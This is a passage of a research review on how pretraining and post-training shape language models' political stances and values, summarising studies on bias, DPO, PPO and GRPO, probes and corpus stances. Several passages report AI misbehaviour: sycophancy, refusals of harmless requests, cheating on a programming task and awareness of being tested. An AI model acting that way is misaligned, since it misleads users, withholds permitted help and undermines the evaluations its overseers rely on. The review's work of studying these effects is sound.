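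There is some reason to expect that tuning often brings out what a model already learned in pretraining. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis behind LIMA, a model that did well after fine-tuning on just 1,000 curated examples. The hypothesis is that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly teaches style and format. It is less clear whether opinions also come mainly from pretraining.

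*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested the distinction on cognitive biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. On one measure of belief bias, which runs from −1 to 1, the base versions of OLMo and T5 (an older Google model) scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each model's own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. On its own, this before-and-after comparison suggests that the fine-tuning data created two opposite biases.

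The researchers then swapped the datasets, fine-tuning each base model on the other's data as well as its own, with three random seeds for each combination. Most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models above it. Across 32 biases, the models also grouped better by base model than by fine-tuning data, but the grouping was loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here includes those differences as well as the text.

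Stances on immigration seem to depend more on the tuning data. Bhatia and colleagues tuned the same base models on WildChat and on Alpaca, and the two sets of models ended up with different stances. A hidden lean in the base models can't explain that difference, though it could explain part of what the two sets have in common.

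## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Bhatia and colleagues could separate the effects of the tuning data from those of the base model because they trained the models themselves. Most researchers have used an older method that takes much less compute. They ask a base model and the chat model that a developer built from it the same questions, and attribute the difference in answers to post-training.

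### The early comparisons

Perez and colleagues made an early large comparison of this kind in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they had a language model write the questions, such as statements that a political liberal would agree with, and asked people to check a sample. They tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores answers with a reward model.

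RLHF made the models agree more often with both liberal and conservative statements, and with both Christian and atheist ones. Agreement with liberal statements rose more than agreement with conservative ones, so the net shift was to the left, but much of the change was a greater readiness to agree with anything. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the rest came from raters rewarding nice, helpful answers, which taught the models to answer every question, including political ones, as a nice, helpful person would. If so, raters could have moved the models to the left without reading any political answers.

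*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to opinion surveys with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. The figures here come from *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary of that work. The similarity score depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other, and 1 is a perfect match. Against the whole population, OpenAI's davinci, a base model, scored 0.791, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, scored 0.700. Even the least typical demographic group scored 0.865. The RLHF models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, but text-davinci-003 scored only 0.718 against Democrats and 0.679 against Republicans, so it wasn't a good match for either.

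The drop in representativeness from 0.791 to 0.700 may have occurred because the model became more decisive, not because its opinions changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers evenly over the options, and an even spread is never as far from a group's answers as a confident wrong answer can be.

Rozado's comparison covered more models. Chat models mostly leaned left, and base models scored near the centre. He ran every test ten times on each of his 24 chat models, for a total of 2,640 test runs, with randomly chosen wording around every question.

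Results like these support a common argument:

1. The base model is neutral.
2. The tuned model leans left.
3. Nothing changed between them except post-training.
4. So post-training created the lean.

### Whether the base model is neutral

Rozado's base-model results can't establish this because the models' answers were so noisy. Rozado thinks the models scored near the centre because answers on both sides cancelled out, not because they were consistently moderate.

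Bladon and Bent (2026) present better evidence in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example by one shooting down the other's military aircraft. They asked the model which country had acted more justifiably and, as a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries. Their main analysis uses the 31 scenarios on which models usually answered the two questions consistently. A model's score for China is its log-odds of favouring China over the other country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

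This base model put more than 99% of its probability on the two permitted options, but a model can do that without taking the scenario into account. If it merely prefers the label "A", swapping the countries brings its score to zero. Bladon and Bent argue that their questions can detect a preference in this model family, because they detected one in the chat version. That shows only that the questions work on a model that has learned to answer questions. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have hidden biases that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

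It is also generous to call some of the other base models "neutral". Leaving aside one unusual case, all six scores for China were unfavourable, ranging from −0.73 to −0.15. The lowest amounts to odds of about 2 to 1 against China.

Other base models clearly lean politically. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times in a contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Among the base versions, Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden all 100 times, Llama-3-70B 85 times and Mixtral-8×7B 47 times. The chat versions of all three chose him every time. The researchers also asked the models about both candidates' policies on 45 topics, and the table shows how much more positive the tone of the answers was for Biden.

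| Question | Base models | Tuned models | Base gap as a share of tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the candidate's policies? | 0.127 | 0.184 | 69% |
| What are their positive impacts? | 0.070 | 0.159 | 44% |
| What are their negative impacts? | 0.012 | 0.117 | 10% |

More than two thirds of the gap on the plain question about policies was there before tuning, while almost none of the gap on negative impacts was. But the scorer uses a dictionary of positive and negative words, so a policy to "protect" something may score better than a policy to "ban" something, whatever the model's stance. Ceron and colleagues compared models' stances with those in the training text and likewise found that the two already matched in most base models and still matched after post-training.

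A "base" model may also already contain some post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares how often base and tuned models change an answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion from the user. In four of five families, the base model did so at most 4% as often as the tuned one. The exception was Qwen2.5, for which Alibaba had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. In a before-and-after comparison, anything the base model learned from those chat models counts as an effect of pretraining. The base model that scored −0.15 on China also belongs to the Qwen2.5 series.

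GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the unusual case in Bladon and Bent's study. Its base model had stronger preferences between countries than any other base model, and tuning weakened them. The researchers suspect that the base model had already learned from instruction data, but they couldn't check.

### Whether the tuned model leans left

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political. The base model was partisan in both directions. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat version gave a balanced overview on every political prompt. For this model and these prompts, post-training therefore removed partisanship, whereas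 the usual argument is that it adds it. Tam suggests that the left lean in studies such as Rozado's may come from forcing a model to agree or disagree when it would otherwise present both sides.

But forced choice can't fully explain the political lean. Potter and colleagues let 18 chat models answer in their own words and still found a lean toward Biden. The models refused to describe the negative impacts of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. When asked about positive impacts, they wrote an average of 170 words about Biden's policies and 147 about Trump's. A value profile that counts refusals as neutral, as Bhatia and colleagues' definition does, will miss the difference in refusals.

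The size of the shift also depends on the language of the questions. In English, post-training raised Qwen 2.5's score for China by 3.06. In Chinese, Bladon and Bent's figures imply a shift of 1.94. Both shifts are large, but an English-only study would overstate the effect on Chinese-speaking users.

### What else changes between the checkpoints

Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, and this can change its score without changing its opinions. Suppose a base model answers 60% of two-choice questions at random and gives the left-wing answer to 70% of the rest, so that 58% of all its answers are left-wing. If post-training only teaches it to stop answering at random, that figure will rise to 70%.

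The prompts usually change too. To reduce refusals, Bladon and Bent began each chat prompt with a sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives. They left it out for base models and report that this made no important difference. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had to change the prompts much more. They tested models on everyday moral dilemmas with two possible actions, and recorded which values each action favoured. They tried at least 20 prompts on each of three base models. Llama-2-70B chose "Action 1" in all 30 dilemmas they checked, and Mixtral-8×7B repeated the question. Only Llama-3-70B could do the task, and only after seeing four worked examples, which the chat version did not get. One example recommends confronting campers who have broken park rules, so the examples may have influenced the base model's choices.

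With that reservation, the results for Llama-3-70B suggest that post-training affects some values much more than others. The chat version gave more weight to joy, anticipation and optimism than the base model, and less to sadness. Cultural values hardly changed, and the largest difference Chiu and colleagues mention is in the net preference for traditional values, which fell from 3.64% to 0.08%. They think human raters may have preferred upbeat answers, and that cultural values changed little because Western sources dominate both pretraining and post-training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them. If the second is right, post-training could be reinforcing the cultural values without producing a visible difference between the two models.

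A comparison that isolates post-training still doesn't show which part of it mattered. According to Tam, Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best) and DPO. Demonstrations, raters and any automatic scoring could all contribute to the difference between the two checkpoints. Potter and colleagues say that their results don't show which component strengthened the lean towards Biden.

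Rozado showed that supervised fine-tuning alone can shift a model's political leaning. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers, and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning material. On his tests, the first moved left and the second moved right, as he intended. A third, trained on text meant to reconcile the two sides, moved towards the centre. These experiments show that a developer could shift a model with a small amount of data, but they don't show what the makers of the 24 chat models actually did.

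Rozado doesn't accuse those companies of adding a lean on purpose. He suggests it could be a by-product of the instructions they gave raters, or of cultural norms that the models extended to politics. Many developers may also have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models may have picked up its leanings. He doubts that this explains every model, since each would have needed enough of that data to determine its politics.

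### Looking inside the network

Answers alone can't reveal a hidden lean, so some researchers compare what happens inside the two checkpoints. As a model reads, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In earlier work on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Tam looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates Republicans from Democrats. Tam trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe would rank a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The partisan score of any text is then

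s = h · ω

where h is the list of 4,096 activations and ω is the list of the probe's weights. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

Tam scored the 84 unfinished sentences in both versions of the model. The base model's scores ranged from −0.500 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The chat version's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the variance fell by a factor of about 11.

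Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and picked out five features that matched partisan talking points. The base model sometimes used them on the 84 prompts, but the chat version never did. When Tam added the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

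The experiments support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The probe was trained on the chat version, so it shows that the chat version can still tell the parties apart, but not whether the base model separated them along the same direction. Tam acknowledges that reading the base model's scores as partisan would require a probe trained on the base model itself. The evidence for continuity is that the base model's continuations seemed to match its scores. Adding a feature also changed the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, but this is true by arithmetic and is not evidence of how either model represents politics.

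These scores can also reflect style. The chat version averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam traces 68% of this to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the contribution from individual features came from one for formal, numbered lists. Republicans used such lists more in the tweets that activated the feature most strongly. The drop in variance might also be partly stylistic, since the chat version is about to write a similar structured overview whatever the topic. These results come from one fairly small model, and the experiments that added features used only 12 prompts.

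*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* studies a different trait but includes base models. Probes trained on them detected the biases only slightly better than chance in the four families other than Qwen (0.52 to 0.61, where 0.50 is chance). This suggests that tuning mostly created these biases, though it may also have changed how models use prompts more generally. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten reports that Perez and colleagues' larger models tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that RLHF barely mattered. But Perez and colleagues gave the model a biography of the user before each question, so a base model may have agreed simply because agreement was the most likely continuation of the conversation.

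Researchers can also compare activations without choosing a trait beforehand. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. Then they translated the average difference into words, or added it to the activations while the model was writing. For a model that had learned to love cats from training only on lists of numbers, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty".

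They tested this on 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An AI agent that could see the differences and question the models five times identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even when it could question the models 50 times. For attribution, this method improves on comparing answers because it gives a clue to what was in the training data when the developer hasn't released it.

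Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning. The traces seem to arise when every training example shares a theme, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removes them. Fine-tuning only on political magazines, as Rozado did, would probably leave a trace, but a lean learned from a few thousand political conversations among two million others probably would not.

### What the difference identifies

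If both models get the same prompts and can answer them, the difference between the checkpoints before and after post-training measures the total effect of one developer's post-training on one model's answers. If there is no difference, individual parts of post-training may still have had effects that cancelled out. For example, demonstrations could raise support for immigration and training with a judge could lower it again.

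Comparing several models before and after post-training can narrow down the possible explanations a little. In Bladon and Bent's study, post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, although only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. A split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.03). If post-training only taught models to answer, we wouldn't expect the shift to depend on the developer's country.

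But Chinese developers may also have used pretraining text that favoured China, a bias that post-training then brought out. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, somebody would have to apply Alibaba's post-training to Mistral's base model, and Mistral's to Alibaba's. Bladon and Bent's title credits "the humans", but their comparison covers everything after pretraining, including any demonstrations that other language models wrote.

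## Demonstrations, preference labels and training order in controlled runs

Bhatia and colleagues did their own post-training on four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on either WildChat or Alpaca, then trained the fine-tuned models on preference pairs, saving checkpoints throughout. They scored every checkpoint on the same 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries.

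Two measures describe how a model's stances change during training. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of one stance on one topic between two checkpoints. If the neutral share of a model's answers on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude for "neutral" is +0.38. Drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its eventual peak or low point.

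### What the demonstrations did

When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps over about 6,000 steps of training, so the change was essentially complete by the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

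These results resemble the stances in the demonstrations. In samples from the two datasets, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral on the topic, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations by type and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the "neutrality" that models learned from WildChat is therefore probably GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer.

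However, the two datasets differ in more than stance. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations, while Alpaca has about 47,000 synthetic tasks. A cleaner test would reverse the stances in one dataset and change nothing else.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, using about 61,000 pairs from each. UltraFeedback contains AI ratings of answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, while HH-RLHF contains human choices between answers based on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin. With all three methods, the models' stances stayed close to where supervised fine-tuning had left them.

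Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data, rather than preference training itself, explained why the models' values changed so little. They measured each pair's value gap, the difference in stance between the preferred and the rejected answer. They scored both answers as probabilities of support, neutral and oppose, and took the Euclidean distance between the two sets of numbers. For example, the distance between scores of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is 0.14. If one answer fully supports immigration and the other fully opposes it, the distance is 1.41, the largest possible. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap.

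However, a chart of distances doesn't show whether the preferred answers nearly always lean the same way. If they did in a few hundred pairs with large gaps, those pairs might still shift a model's values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method that records direction. For each of 66 values, a language model estimates the probability that a judge who holds that value would prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or have no preference. Developers could use this to pick out the pairs in an existing dataset that favour a particular value.

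### Reversing the labels

To test whether the small gap was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large one. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each prompt twice, once as a strong supporter and once as a strong opponent. They labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs, then swapped the labels in the other and changed nothing else. The table gives the changes on immigration for the smaller Llama model, starting from its WildChat version.

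| Method | Preferred answers | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supportive | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Opposed | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Supportive | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Opposed | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Supportive | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Opposed | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

DPO on the standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had barely changed this model's stances, but DPO on the synthetic pairs moved them by about half the scale in whichever direction the labels favored. The earlier small effect therefore came from the datasets, not from DPO itself. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the value gap, though, because every synthetic pair concerns one of the 11 topics and most pairs in the standard datasets don't. The standard datasets may also have had little effect because they contain too few relevant pairs.

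Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already takes but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. Their Llama results don't fully fit this conclusion. On abortion, Llama's opposition rose by 0.90 when they preferred opposed answers, and its support rose by 0.84 when they preferred supportive ones. Opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, so it must have become the majority stance on each. Qwen3 4B fits the conclusion better, at least on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 in one run and opposition by only 0.16 in the other. In Llama, DPO mostly turned neutral answers into partisan ones, and few answers switched sides.

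A larger value of DPO's setting β keeps the model closer to its starting point, although Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect the other way round. DPO multiplies β by the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and training pushes that product up. The product has to reach about 2.2 for the model to assign a 90% probability to the rater's choice. That requires the log-odds to rise by about 22 when β is 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used, but by only about 4.4 when β is 0.5.

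The comparison between methods is also weakened by differences in learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights. Bhatia and colleagues ran PPO and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and DPO at 10⁻⁵, 20 times as high. These settings are standard for each method, so the table is a fair guide to what a developer following common practice would see, but it can't show that the methods themselves differ by this much. They attribute SimPO's small shifts to its margin, because training changes the model little once the preferred answer wins by enough. But changing the margin hardly affected the result, which fits a low learning rate at least as well. For PPO, they did find that weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model allowed larger changes.

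PPO also had a much stronger effect after Alpaca than after WildChat. When Bhatia and colleagues used preference labels that favored answers opposing immigration, PPO raised the model's opposition by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. However, their appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in every Alpaca run, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the figures can be right for at most one of the two models. If they are right for either, PPO's weak effect after WildChat was partly due to WildChat. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides rarely writes a partisan answer for PPO's reward model to score, whereas a model trained on Alpaca often does.

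### Two production pipelines

Company models go through far more training than these, but the limited evidence on them is similarly mixed. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how much the stages after supervised fine-tuning contribute. They fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual supervised data and compared them with the finished products. The two kinds of model were very similar. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, awareness of being tested, and cheating on a programming task. The team also used automatic raters to look for problem behaviours in answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

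The team was surprised by this and doesn't extend the claim to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini. The tests measured safety behaviour, not political stances. They also can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of pretraining, because both kinds of model had been through pretraining and trained on demonstrations. If finished Gemini models wrote some of those demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning could pass on behaviour that the earlier models had learned through reinforcement learning.

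Values do not always settle during supervised fine-tuning. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat version through post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, an online account of the work, the researchers ranked Olmo's values by which one its answers favoured when two conflicted. The ranking changed substantially during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and much less during reinforcement learning.

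Sun and colleagues also predicted the DPO changes from the preference data without training a model. They compared the activations for the preferred and rejected answers with each value's direction in activation space, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. But according to a summary from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. The prediction method had probably detected refusals rather than many separate values. The Olmo pairs compare a large model's answers with a much smaller one's, and the two may well have refused at different rates. Even so, preference data did change the model's behaviour in this public pipeline.

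### Crossing base model, feedback data and method

None of these experiments directly compares the starting model, the preference dataset and the training method. That requires a crossed design, which trains a model with every combination of the three. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design with two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO), for eight combinations in all.

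They measured a trade-off in politeness. In a typical scenario, somebody bakes a cake and asks what a friend thought of it. The prompt gives the friend's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". Murthy and colleagues then fit a formula from research on human conversation:

P(u) ∝ exp( α [ ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u) ] )

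P(u) is the probability of choosing reply u. U_inf is higher when the listener can work out the real rating from the reply, and U_soc is higher when the reply makes the listener think the rating was good. U_pre is higher when the reply makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The ω values are the weights on these three aims, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives the model's ω values, which serve as a small value profile.

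The starting model mattered most. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, whatever the dataset and method. As expected, UltraFeedback made both models more informative and HH-RLHF made them put more weight on the listener's feelings, but neither dataset made the two models converge. DPO and PPO gave mostly similar results, except on the balance that the speaker wanted to project. There, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about the same point, while DPO left Qwen leaning almost entirely towards honesty. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training.

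These results don't show that pretraining outweighs post-training. Both starting models were finished chat models, so the "base model" effect includes everything Alibaba and Meta did after pretraining. The comparison probably also understates the difference between methods, because training lasted only one pass through the data and the PPO reward model had been trained on parts of both datasets. Given Bhatia and colleagues' results, a small dataset effect is also to be expected with preference pairs that differ little in values.

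### Mixing opinions in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They chose multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys where two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. One pair of groups was Democrats and Republicans, and the other pairs differed in education or religion. For politics, they reworded 100 of the 200 questions in 25 ways each to make 2,500 training examples and kept the other 100 for testing.

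The researchers could supply either group's answer for every example, so they built 11 versions of the data that differed only in the share of Democratic answers, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the share determines which answer the model copies. In DPO, both answers are always present, and the share determines how often the Democratic one is preferred. In GRPO, it determines how often the reward goes to the Democratic answer.

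The controlled runs trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others went on to DPO, to GRPO, or to both in either order. The last stage of each path used an unbalanced mixture. Earlier stages used a 50/50 mixture, so the models mostly entered the last stage without a clear preference.

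The agreement score compares how often the finished model's answer matches each group:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the most common answer of group 1 and group 2. The score is 0.5 when the model agrees with both equally. The amplification score is the agreement score minus group 1's share of the data when that share is above 0.5, and the share minus the agreement score when it is below 0.5. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model matches the Democrats on 84 questions, the Republicans on 14, and neither on two. Its agreement score is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification score is 0.16, so it leans further than its data.

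The next table shows Liu and colleagues' amplification scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

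On questions covered in training, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. On new questions, the models still moved towards the majority in their data, but by less than the data's imbalance.

Part of this amplification comes from the scoring method. Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 70/30 mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question and would be scored as agreeing with Democrats 100% of the time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all for supervised fine-tuning alone, but it didn't disappear. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data.

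More seriously, the models seem to have learned option numbers as well as opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the trend reversed in most cases, so that more Democratic training data led to fewer Democratic answers. A model that has memorised "answer 2" for a question will pick whichever option is now second. The experiment is good evidence of how strongly each method teaches a choice, but weaker evidence that the models would argue for these positions in conversation.

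### Why the order matters

Liu and colleagues found much less amplification when GRPO followed DPO than when DPO followed GRPO (4.4 points against 12.9), and the difference went the same way in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. Tamine and colleagues had found that order made little difference, but they changed the order of datasets within DPO and similar methods, not the order of the methods.

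Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO removes the variety GRPO depends on. If the model picks one option 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the eight answers that GRPO samples will all agree only about 2% of the time. If DPO has already pushed the model to 98% on one option, all eight will agree about 85% of the time, and GRPO will learn almost nothing from that question. The models' confidence, measured from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain), fits this explanation. With balanced data, it was below 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning alone, about 0.7 after DPO, and over 0.9 after DPO followed by GRPO. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it doesn't depend on variety in the model's own answers and works about as well after GRPO as before.

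A training stage therefore has no fixed share of the final value profile. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the political questions, GRPO straight after supervised fine-tuning amplified opinions by an average of 11.4 points. The same GRPO training on the same data amplified them by 0.2 points when a balanced DPO stage came before it. Someone who saw only the version with DPO might conclude that GRPO hardly amplifies opinions, when the DPO stage had probably left it little to learn from.

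### Removing a preference that is already there

A developer who finds an unwanted political lean usually has to correct an existing model. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of each base model by fine-tuning it on 11 mixtures of answers, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version further on each of the 11 mixtures and checked whether any mixture could make it agree equally with both parties.

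A second round of supervised fine-tuning could always neutralise the model, however extreme it had been, using data with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO kept more of the original preference. Balanced data left the models about where they were, and neutralising a strongly Republican model with DPO required data with a clear Democratic majority. Some training paths did not reach neutrality with any mixture, as the table shows.

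| Training after the first SFT stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 of 11 failed | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| DPO alone or GRPO alone | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The design makes the longer paths look worse because only the last stage used the corrective mixture, so a model on a longer path had two rounds of training on the unwanted opinions before the correction began. It also makes supervised fine-tuning look better, because its learning rate was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. A developer can reasonably conclude that a second round of fine-tuning at ordinary settings works well, but it is much less clear whether copying answers is inherently better at removing a preference than comparing them.

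Even a successful correction may not erase the effects of earlier training. Liu and colleagues took models that the first stage had made Republican and a second stage had made Democratic, and halved the weight changes from the second stage. The models switched to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models that had been Democratic after both stages switched on only 1%. Both groups had favoured Democratic answers before the halving, so a value profile wouldn't have shown this difference in their histories.

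### Passing on a preference through unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's opinions can reach another model through demonstrations unrelated to politics. They chose pairs of trained Llama models with opposite preferences as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sources: sentences with a missing word, multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics problems. Smaller student models then learned to copy the answers. On average, the two teachers in a pair differed by 62.8 points in agreement on the survey questions covered in their training. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

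These gaps are small, and any one of them could be due to chance, since changing only the random seed in a separate test typically moved a model's agreement score by 1 to 8 points. But the average gap was positive for every student model, source of questions, pair of groups and way the researchers had trained the teachers, which would be surprising if chance were the only cause. Option numbers may explain some of the effect. The teachers in a pair sometimes differed by as much as 65 points in how often they chose "1" for the missing word, and a student that copied this habit would carry it over to the numbered survey questions. But preferences also passed to students through the exam questions, which used letters, and the mathematics answers, which were free text. Searching such demonstrations for political content would not reveal that they influenced the students' opinions.

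## Matching a model's stances to its pretraining text

Liu and colleagues started from finished base models, so they couldn't trace the source of any leanings those models already had. The direct test would be to repeat pretraining with different text, but few researchers can afford that. A cheaper approach is to compare the positions expressed in the pretraining text with the model's stances on the same topics.

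### Measuring the politics of a corpus

Ceron and colleagues made this comparison for three model families whose public training data hardly overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They drew random samples of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, the political label counted. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean.

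To compare topics, they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as restrictive migration policy. The corpus's stance on a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. The Pile's 459 documents for restrictive migration policy and 533 against it give a stance of −0.07, which is close to balanced.

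Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six forms, combined these with 12 prompts and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers to give each model a score between −1 and 1 on every policy. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's eight scores and those of its training data, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

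| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (second stage) | Olmo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
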